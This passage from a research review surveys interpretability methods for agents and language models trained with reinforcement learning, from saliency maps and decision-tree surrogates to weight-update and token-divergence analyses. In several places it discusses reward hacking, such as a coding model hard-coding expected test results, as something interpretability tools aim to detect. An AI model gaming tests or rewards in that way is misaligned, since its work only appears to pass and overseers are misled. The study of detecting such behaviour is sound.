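In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as the weights trained with reinforcement learning. Showing GEPA some attempts by a model trained with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, even without that model's chain of thought. This is close to what VIPER does, but with a prompt instead of a decision tree. Like any surrogate, the prompt may behave differently from the model it imitates.

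The prompt also describes only the behaviour that optimisation adds. In an early version of the word-chain task, the frozen model often skipped the self-criticism before any optimisation, so the prompt did not need to mention that exploit. A developer who wants to use prompts to find flaws in a reward may have to start with a model that does not already exploit them.

### Named concepts before the output

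A concept bottleneck makes a network compute scores for recognisable concepts and then derive its output from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) used this design to classify and generate text, and showed that changing the concept scores could steer the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger version, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and fills in masked tokens block by block instead of writing strictly from left to right.

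A module just before the output layer splits the network's internal state into labelled concepts, concepts learned without labels, and a remainder. Each possible token's score is exactly the sum of these parts' contributions. To supply the labels, the team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator to tag the training text with them. At most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to any one prediction, so a reader can list them in order of influence.

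This accounting is exact only for the last step. An ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, still computes the concept scores, and its workings are as hard to read as before. Most of the concepts are topics, so a strong score for "software testing" would not distinguish an honest repair of the date reader from a patch that stores the expected results.

Steerling-8B's training ends with SFT and includes no reinforcement learning. Madsen and colleagues name rewards expressed over concepts as future work. After SFT, the labelled concepts matched their names slightly better, with the score rising from 3.77 to 3.81. But they also overlapped more with the unlabelled concepts, on a measure that should be low and rose from 1.55 to 2.86. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning would increase this overlap further.

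After supervised fine-tuning, the model averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of making the model readable, because the models it was compared with had between 2 and 16 times as much training compute.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) simplify the network itself. After every training update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training proceeds. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

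The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could do the task while the rest of the model was held at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks the opening quote and another that distinguishes single from double. A later layer uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

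Researchers can use such an explanation to predict a model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues found that one model tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and when given one, the model did close nested lists with too few brackets.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. Other components have several meanings, particularly in harder tasks. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of equal ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes keeping larger sparse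 models interpretable as a challenge.

Gao and colleagues report no reinforcement learning, but *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) applies GRPO to related models. These networks had about 416 million parameters, with between 0% and 90% of them equal to zero, and predicted the next step of short logic proofs. Some proofs needed one rule and others needed a combination of rules. When the starting model had already been trained on both kinds, GRPO raised accuracy on the combined proofs from 43.8% to 68.5% with moderately varied training data, and from 46.7% to 78.0% with more varied data.

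In one network with 75% of its weights at zero, Sheng and Fu then disabled the components used in the combined proofs but not in the corresponding single-rule proofs. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while single-rule accuracy stayed above 99%. The trained model therefore needs these components to combine rules. The experiment did not establish what any of them represents, or test whether they represented the same thing before GRPO.

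Such a test would need a reliable way to match components between two networks, and Sheng and Fu found that a common method is fragile. They compared the ten most heavily used attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in a dense network and a sparse one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.67 when they broke ties by list order and 0.03 when they broke them at random. Their networks were also much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues, so their components may have been harder to interpret.

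### Policies that choose features

Another approach freezes the language model and trains a small policy to adjust it through features from a sparse autoencoder. In *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026), the policy reads the activations at one layer and picks one of about 16,000 features to amplify before each token. PPO trains the policy on rewards such as a correct answer, and every intervention is logged. *SAEPO* (2026) also combines a sparse autoencoder with reinforcement learning, but uses the autoencoder only to estimate which tokens deserve credit, so the learned strategy is still stored in ordinary weights.

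The experiments used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Gemma's MMLU score rose by 3.3 points, but nearly all of that came from answering in the right format. The original model scored 55.19% when forced to output A, B, C or D, and the learned policy scored 55.55%. On HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the score rose from 41.5% to 49.1%, though always amplifying the most active feature achieved 48.0%. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the test score. A version that acted on several layers reached 87.1%, but it no longer tied each effect to a single feature.

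Because the model and autoencoder are frozen, training cannot redefine a feature, but the feature's label may already have been wrong. Cho and colleagues also found that labels alone were of limited use for predicting what an intervention would do. The log does not record why the policy chose a feature, because a small neural network makes that choice.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained an adapter that can amplify or suppress many features at once. Their method is called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, but it learns from fixed preference pairs, as standard DPO does. They applied it to Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, then switched off groups of adjustments to see which the adapter relied on. In the smaller model, switching off adjustments to style and formatting features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12,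 while switching off adjustments to features for matters such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. The pattern was weaker in the larger model. A language model had sorted the features into these groups using their descriptions, and its labels agreed moderately with human labels.

The adapter evidently learned that presentation was an easy way to satisfy the preference data. It is less clear whether ordinary fine-tuning leads to the same strategy. With the adapter, the larger model's GSM8K score fell from 75.7% to zero, while a fully fine-tuned version scored 77.8%, even though the adapter achieved the lower preference loss. The two learned very different ways to satisfy the same objective, so the adapter's features are better evidence of what the preference data rewards than of what the fully fine-tuned model learned.

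## Explaining a trained agent's choices afterwards

Researchers use post-hoc methods to explain an opaque network's choices, because training a readable replacement produces a different agent. They first tried many of these methods on video games, where a simulator can replay or change any moment.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap over the agent's input that shows which parts most influenced its action. Making one requires the network and a single frame of the game. In the version by Greydanus and colleagues, which Milani and colleagues summarise, a program blurs one small patch of the frame, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. It repeats this across the frame and colours each patch by the size of the change. Other versions calculate sensitivity from gradients or paint over whole objects with the background colour.

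In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top layers. If a trained agent's saliency map highlights the area around a tunnel, it shows only that the network's output is sensitive to those pixels. A viewer may naturally conclude that the agent aims for tunnels, but that is an inference the map doesn't establish.

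Atrey, Clary and Jensen (*Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 2019) found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

They then tested three claims of their own with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher move objects and then redraws the screen. Shifting a wall of bricks sideways still produces a proper game screen, whereas blurred patches never occur in real play, so the network's response to them may mean little.

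The researchers tested the tunnel claim by shifting the bricks left and right. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern, so the brightness depended heavily on location.

The next test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character, possibly because the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because it died early, so the score did matter. Yet saliency changed over time almost as it did in ordinary play.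 Changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the maps were a poor guide to how badly the agent was doing.

Enemies close to the agent's character also seemed brighter on the saliency map, as if the agent had learned to watch for them, but this pattern was mostly the viewer's impression. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, depending on the enemy. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation stayed between −0.06 and 0.04.

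These tests covered two games and one training algorithm. In the tunnel and enemy tests, the researchers measured the maps rather than the agent's moves, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels or avoid nearby enemies. The tests show that the maps are poor evidence that it does either.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which then need a separate test. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from interviews with ten practitioners. One of them, who trained agents for StarCraft II, saw from a saliency map that the agent was focusing on useless background. The developer suspected that a misleading extra reward was the cause, tested this by changing the algorithm and retraining the agent, and reported that the change worked.

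Some researchers want to use the maps more systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how the maps change during training. It cites an earlier study in which the maps of Atari agents gradually came to resemble human players' gaze, a trend that accompanied better performance. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, object to a similar comparison, arguing that human gaze is only a stand-in for the machine's own computation.

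### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state is a version of the current state, changed as little as possible, in which the agent would act differently. For example, removing one enemy from a Space Invaders screen might change the agent's choice from "move left and shoot" to "move right". The method for generating these states takes a frame and an alternative action and produces an altered frame that a person can compare with the original.

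A search over raw pixels can end in noise too faint to see, which changes the action but explains nothing. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, search the agent's internal summary of the screen instead. They compress this summary to a point w₀ and look for a point w that minimises

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′)),

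where p(a′) is the probability of the alternative action at w. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the alternative becomes more likely. A generator network, trained on 25 million frames of the agent's play, then draws a screen to match the new action probabilities. It also receives an encoding of the original frame, from which training has removed information about the action.

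The researchers tested the pictures on 30 people who were not experts in machine learning. They each watched videos of two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores, one of which could not see its own ship. From the videos alone, 57% identified the flawed agent and nobody could name the flaw. After seeing 20 counterfactual explanations, 90% identified the agent and 60% named the flaw. The ship never moved in the flawed agent's pictures, which was a strong clue. However, the researchers had tuned the generator for that agent to make the changes more visible, which may have helped.

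Another 30 people saw real frames from a log of play. Each was the closest match among frames where the agent had acted differently. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, which could be due to chance. Even in a log of 25 million frames, the closest match often differed in many ways, so people could not tell which difference mattered.

The generated pictures can show things that never happen in the game. One picture for the submarine game Seaquest contained two submarines. The search also changes the agent's internal summary rather than the picture itself, so the agent might not take the alternative action if shown the finished picture. Someone relying on the explanation would need to run the agent on the picture to check.

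### Surrogates and fidelity

The rules of a surrogate policy, such as one of VIPER's decision trees, can serve as an explanation of the agent that it copies. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, which *ReShap* (2026) and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) both define as

F = (states in which surrogate and agent choose the same action) / (all states compared).

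This average counts every state equally. Suppose that in 95 of the 100 states in a log of Pong, the ball is far away and a wrong move loses 0.1 points on average. These are the ordinary states. In the other five, the decisive ones, the ball is about to pass the paddle and a wrong move loses 10. Surrogate A matches the agent in all the ordinary states but none of the decisive ones, while surrogate B matches it in 55 ordinary states and all five decisive ones.

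| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states matched | 95 of 95 | 55 of 95 |
| Decisive states matched | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fidelity | 95% | 60% |
| Fidelity weighted by cost | 16% | 93% |

The total loss at stake is 95 × 0.1 + 5 × 10 = 59.5. Surrogate A gets 9.5 of this right, or 16%, and B gets 55.5, or 93%. A developer who chose by plain fidelity would pick A, which misses every ball. The result also depends on whether the agent or the surrogate played the logged games, because they reach different states.

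Published scores can be low even by the plain measure. *xSRL* (2024), which explains agents with a graph of their behaviour, reports a best action fidelity of 63.4% and presents this as evidence that the graph captures the agent effectively. A developer who used that graph to predict the agent's actions would be wrong more than a third of the time.

A surrogate can also match a network closely yet lose whatever made the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict numerical values. Several surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data. Those networks were not agents, but a surrogate for an agent could fail in the same way. One practitioner told Wu and colleagues that a distilled tree gave trivial explanations for simple moves, such as a unit attacking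 because it saw an enemy, and obviously wrong ones for sophisticated moves.

Two policies can make the same moves for different reasons. In Pong, for example, a policy that tracks the opponent can make the same moves as one that tracks the ball. Maier and colleagues argue that fidelity only compares a surrogate with another black box. They have rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in a form that gradient-based explanation methods can analyse, and their two versions reproduce the screen and memory exactly on all 64 games tested. Researchers can now check such methods against a mechanism they know completely, though it is the console's mechanism and not an agent's.

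Fidelity has a different meaning for saliency maps and other methods that point to parts of the input. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test, which removes the parts marked as critical and measures how much the agent's performance drops. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity. But removing part of a frame can create an image the agent has never encountered, and the agent may do badly for that reason alone.

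### Turning a tree into prose

A long path through a decision tree is tedious to read, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to put it into words. They distil the agent into a tree with DAgger, extract the tests that lead to the current action, and give these to the language model with a task description and some worked examples. For comparison, they also replace the path with samples of the agent's states and actions, or give the model no information about the agent's behaviour.

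The main task was a simulated rescue in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers wrote the agents' strategies themselves, so they knew the true reason for each move. Some moves were equally consistent with two strategies, such as exploring every room first and clearing rubble on sight. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90% of these ambiguous cases if it had the tree path. Without the path, it named the right strategy in none of them and assumed that an agent in a rescue task must be trying to rescue someone.

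The researchers also counted false statements presented as fact. They plot the rates without giving exact figures, but describe them as far lower with the tree path than with either alternative. Samples of states and actions sometimes led to more false statements than giving the model no information, because without information it tended to be cautious.

In a study with 29 people, explanations based on the path helped participants predict the agent's next move about as well as a human expert's explanations did, but participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained made-up details. They liked explanations based on the samples about as much as those based on the path, although the sample-based ones were much less useful for prediction. Some participants accepted an explanation they knew did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a different agent. Readers'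 approval is therefore a poor check on these explanations.

Even when the language model describes the path correctly, it repeats any mistake in the tree. The path also covers only the current decision. When the agent was clearing rubble and about to complete a goal, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action correctly in 40% of cases from the path-based explanation, compared with 75% from the sample-based one. The tests also used hand-written strategies, which are probably easier for a tree to copy than those of a large network.

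LangXRL, a system by Wu and colleagues, explains an agent's decisions without using a tree. It works out how a decision would change if the agent had not seen a particular object, and turns the result into sentences. Seven developers found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations with LangXRL than with a baseline method.

### Important moments and influential behaviour

An agent may play for hours, and few people will watch it all. A policy summary is a short selection of clips. The method by Amir and Amir, called HIGHLIGHTS, gives each state an importance score,

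I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over all actions. If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, this score is the same as the weight that VIPER uses to choose training states. The method picks high-scoring states that differ from one another and shows the play around each.

Such clips show what the agent does at important moments, but the viewer has to infer why. The scores also come from the agent's own estimates. If an agent has not learned that a cliff is dangerous, it may value every action at the edge equally, and the summary will leave out the moment a safety reviewer most needs to see.

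Trajectory attribution looks for the stretches of behaviour that shape a policy. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, apply it to agents that balance two goals, such as speed and saving energy, according to weights that the user sets:

1. The trained agent plays 25 episodes for each setting of the weights.
2. A program cuts the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps.
3. A network encodes each segment as a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones.
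4. A smaller policy learns to imitate the agent from all the segments. Further policies learn from the same data with one cluster left out.
5. The researchers compare the rewards of these policies.

With equal weights, the policy trained on all segments for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, scored 1,781 for speed and 2,129 for saving energy. Leaving out one cluster raised speed to 2,387 and lowered energy saving to 1,813. Clips from that cluster showed short, slow hops, which fits the result. Leaving out a cluster of long strides lowered speed to 1,273 and raised energy saving to 2,360.

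These results describe the imitators, which are sometimes poor copies of the original agent. In a swimming task with equal weights, the agent scored 130 for speed and its imitator scored 100. An imitator trained without one of the clusters scored 126, closer to the original. A change of that size could reflect the quality of the imitation rather than the importance of the cluster. The method also needs a new training run for every cluster. Because the segments come from the finished agent's play, the method cannot show which experiences made the agent behave that way.

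### Finding a plan inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the network activations of an agent that played Sokoban, to find out whether it formed plans or only had good habits. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game, yet it played as if it planned ahead and did better when given extra time to compute.

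The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square of the 8 by 8 board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". The network has three layers, and each keeps 32 numbers for every square. The researchers trained linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of these numbers for each possible value. The probes predicted both facts far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board.

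The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the agent was refining a plan. In some levels, the arrows first showed an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one.

A probe can still pick up information that the network holds but never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each possible value, and adding that list to a square's activations pushes the network towards that value. The researchers added "never" along the short route at every step, and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.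 As a control, they added random lists of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure covers 200 levels and five separately trained or randomly generated probes. Random changes succeeded surprisingly often, and results varied widely between random probes, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can keep the agent from taking it. The comparison with random changes is therefore more informative than the success rate alone. The trained probes compare least favorably for the box's route in the first layer.

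This experiment is much stronger evidence than a saliency map could provide. A map might have highlighted the boxes and the squares between them, and a viewer could have read a plan into it. Bush and colleagues avoided such maps because their interpretation can be subjective. They specified which activations held the plan and predicted what the agent would do if those activations were changed, so the experiment could have proved them wrong. If the activations had only correlated with the agent's route without influencing it, changing them would not have made the agent solve the puzzle by the longer route more often than random changes did.

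The researchers also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they do not know whether agents generally learn to plan. Their method also depends on guessing the right concepts in advance. This was easier in Sokoban than it would be in most tasks, because the game's rules are local and this network stores information about each square in a matching position.

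## What reinforcement learning changes in weights and word choices

Researchers who study language models can compare the trained model with a copy saved before reinforcement learning, either weight by weight or word by word. They can start without guesses about concepts, which Bush and colleagues needed for their Sokoban agent.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning, covering seven algorithms that included PPO, GRPO and DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly all layers.

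The researchers then repeated two of the training runs from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The DPO model averaged 41.9% on its tests, compared with 40.3% after full training. A model trained with PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps, scored 72.2% on mathematics, compared with 69.8% after full training. Updating this small group of weights was therefore enough to match full training, but identifying them required a full training run first.

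The reward may have little to do with how few weights reinforcement learning changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues applied SFT to correct answers that the model had written itself, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. When they applied DPO to unfamiliar text, only about 7% did. They conclude that the main cause is training on text the model was already likely to write.

### What counts as a change

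These models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding hides any change smaller than about 0.00006. A typical learning rate for reinforcement learning is 0.000003, and one step moves a weight by roughly that amount, about a twentieth of what is needed to change the rounded value. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same rounded value.

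Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights in which small updates add up, so a weight pushed the same way for 20 steps eventually changes in the rounded version. Without that copy, most updates disappear, as *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports for models that control robots.

Some weight changes are too small to count at a tolerance of 0.00001. Near 0.0005, the values a weight can take are only 0.000004 apart, so a weight can move two steps and still count as unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.00000001, the share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for one PPO model but barely changed for a GRPO model.

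In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight. They found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, on a different and mostly newer set of models. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. The figure of 5% to 30% therefore depends partly on the number format and the size of the training steps.

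Rounding alone does not explain where the visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. In a separate experiment, they rotated the internal coordinates of certain layers without changing the model's outputs. After training, the sets of changed weights in those layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance. Training can therefore change different weights in two models that behave identically, so a map of changed weights cannot identify a strategy by itself.

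### Full rank and rank one

The update to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, the trained weights minus the original ones. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output, with strength σ. The rank is the number of terms with nonzero strength. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rank of the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible.

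That seems to contradict a result from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They kept only the strongest term of each update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update, and added it to the original model. On average, this rank-one version kept 99.17% of the trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests.

Both findings can be true of the same matrix, because rank counts even the faintest terms, including any that come from rounding, while the rank-one test checks whether one direction is enough to score well on a benchmark. For example, an update with 100 terms, the first with strength 2 and the other 99 with strength 1, has rank 100. Its overall size is √(2² + 99 × 1²), or about 10.1, so the strongest term has only about 20% of that size. Cai and colleagues measured a similar share, 19.3%, for DAPO, a variant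 of GRPO, so their enlargement made the term about five times stronger.

Cai and colleagues report in their abstract that a rank-one model recovers over 99% of the performance gains, but the main text divides the rank-one model's accuracy by the fully trained model's. If the original model scored 70% and the trained one 80%, a rank-one model scoring 79.2% would keep 99% of the accuracy but only 92% of the gain. The result also depends on the training method. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the strongest term retained all of the DAPO model's accuracy, 62% of a DPO model's and 2.5% of an SFT model's.

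Research on robots provides better evidence that the strongest directions are necessary. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps or removes the top four terms in one group of layers. On the CALVIN benchmark, the original model scored 61.8, and the trained layers raised this to 87.0. Keeping only the top four terms gave 86.7, while removing them and keeping the rest gave 48.7, which is below the original model's score.

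The weaker terms may still matter for other abilities. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that rank-one versions usually did worse outside mathematics. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on a safety test. Removing the weaker terms could have caused this, or enlarging the remaining one. They also tried discarding the weaker terms every ten steps during training. The model earned less reward on its training problems but did about as well on the test problems, which suggests that some of the discarded change had only helped it fit the training set.

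A rank-one update generally changes every weight in a matrix, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues' second runs changed a minority of the weights. These experiments used different models, but they suggest that very different weight changes can produce nearly the same score.

### Comparing next-token choices

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared what the models write. They took answers by a trained model and, at every position, gave both models the same preceding text. They then measured how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

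JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here p and q are the two distributions, m is their average, and KL(p‖m) is the average of ln(p/m) over tokens drawn from p. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that share no tokens. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and the trained model gives them 0.98 and 0.02, the divergence is about 0.001. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in one model and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other, it is about 0.19.

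The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. After training with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that limits drift from the base model, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions. After DAPO, which allows more drift, it was close to zero at more than 83%. SFT changed many more positions. On average, differences were largest near the start of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end.

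Even where the models differed clearly, the trained model usually favoured a token to which the base model already gave a high probability. Its top-ranked token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these positions for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens, and almost none of SimpleRL's, had a base probability below 0.01. *Sparse but Critical* describes this as selecting among the base model's likely tokens rather than introducing new ones, but allows that the rare exceptions may be important.

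### Swapping tokens between models

To test whether these few differences matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write and took a token from the other wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or 6. The base model finds 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and writes "25 + 16 = 41." For the next word, it gives "So" a probability of 0.8 and "But" 0.2, while the trained model reverses these probabilities. The divergence is 0.19, above a threshold of 0.1, so the trained model supplies the next word, "But". The base model then continues, "multiples of 12 count twice, and there are 8 of them, so the answer is 33." Without the swap, it would probably have written "So the answer is 41."

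The reverse test inserts the base model's "So" into the trained model's answer. The AIME 2024 results below include only swaps that changed the token.

| Training | Tokens inserted | Average swaps per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained into base | 38 | 3.86% | 8.23% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base into trained | 29 | 5% | 25.52% | under 8.3% |
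| DAPO | Trained into base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.23% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base into trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gains did not depend on one decisive word. The base model relied on the trained model throughout, both to find where to swap and to choose which tokens to use. Many of the swapped tokens were harder to interpret than "So" and "But". The original token and its replacement often seemed interchangeable to a human reader but led to different lines of reasoning.

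### New abilities or more reliable ones

A base model can be almost certain never to write a particular answer even if each choice in it is individually likely. If the model would make each of 38 choices half the time, it would make all of them about once in 275 billion attempts. But other wordings can also reach the right answer, so one has to let the base model try many times to find out whether it can solve a problem.

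Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but pass@200 falls from about 99% to 50% because it no longer solves the second.

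*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when given one attempt per problem (k = 1), but worse when given many (large k). This held for several model families and algorithms, on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The base models could already sample the reasoning that the trained models produced. The paper concludes that the base model limits what this training can achieve, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new reasoning patterns.

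The developers of ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training, argue that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and report that it solved some problems that its starting model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same argument for training with a curriculum. Zhu and colleagues found 38.4% of weights unchanged in a ProRL model, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% in three other runs from the same starting model. The lower share is consistent with longer training but does not show whether the model gained new abilities.

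High pass@k can come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting the right one within 1,000 attempts. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for code with thorough tests, because a random program almost never passes. Repeated failure is also weak evidence that an ability is missing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

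The dispute is therefore partly about how rare a success can be before it stops counting as an ability. Fairly strong evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR runs mostly make existing solutions more likely, but ProRL's results are a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning is limited to this.

### From a small change to a strategy

A small change can still produce a very different strategy. Suppose a coding model has just read the tests for its date parser, and the next token determines whether it fixes the code or hard-codes the expected results. Even if the base model cheats 30% of the time and the trained model 95%, the two may differ at only a few positions in each answer, and every token may be one the base model could plausibly have written. Comparing the two models at each position would show an investigator where the choice happens, but only if the test prompts include a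 chance to cheat.

Knowing which weights changed during training can suggest why a model's performance changed, but that explanation needs its own test. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO and with SFT. Both methods made their largest changes to the query and key weights, which help determine which tokens each attention head attends to. SFT made larger changes overall and also affected the middle layers' MLPs, which process each token separately. The researchers suspected that this was why SFT hurt the model's performance on knowledge tests more than GRPO did. But when they froze parts of the model during training, scores rose on one such test and fell on others, so the cause remained unclear.

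## What reinforcement learning changes in internal features

Comparing weights or next-token probabilities shows where a model changed, but not which concepts the change involves. To find those concepts, researchers study the activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes and generates text. Researchers generally think a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so they first rewrite the activations as a combination of features.

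### How a sparse autoencoder works

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that list. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the list has 1,536 numbers. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a sparse autoencoder on it:

x̃ = (x − μ) / s

z = TopK(W_enc x̃ + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

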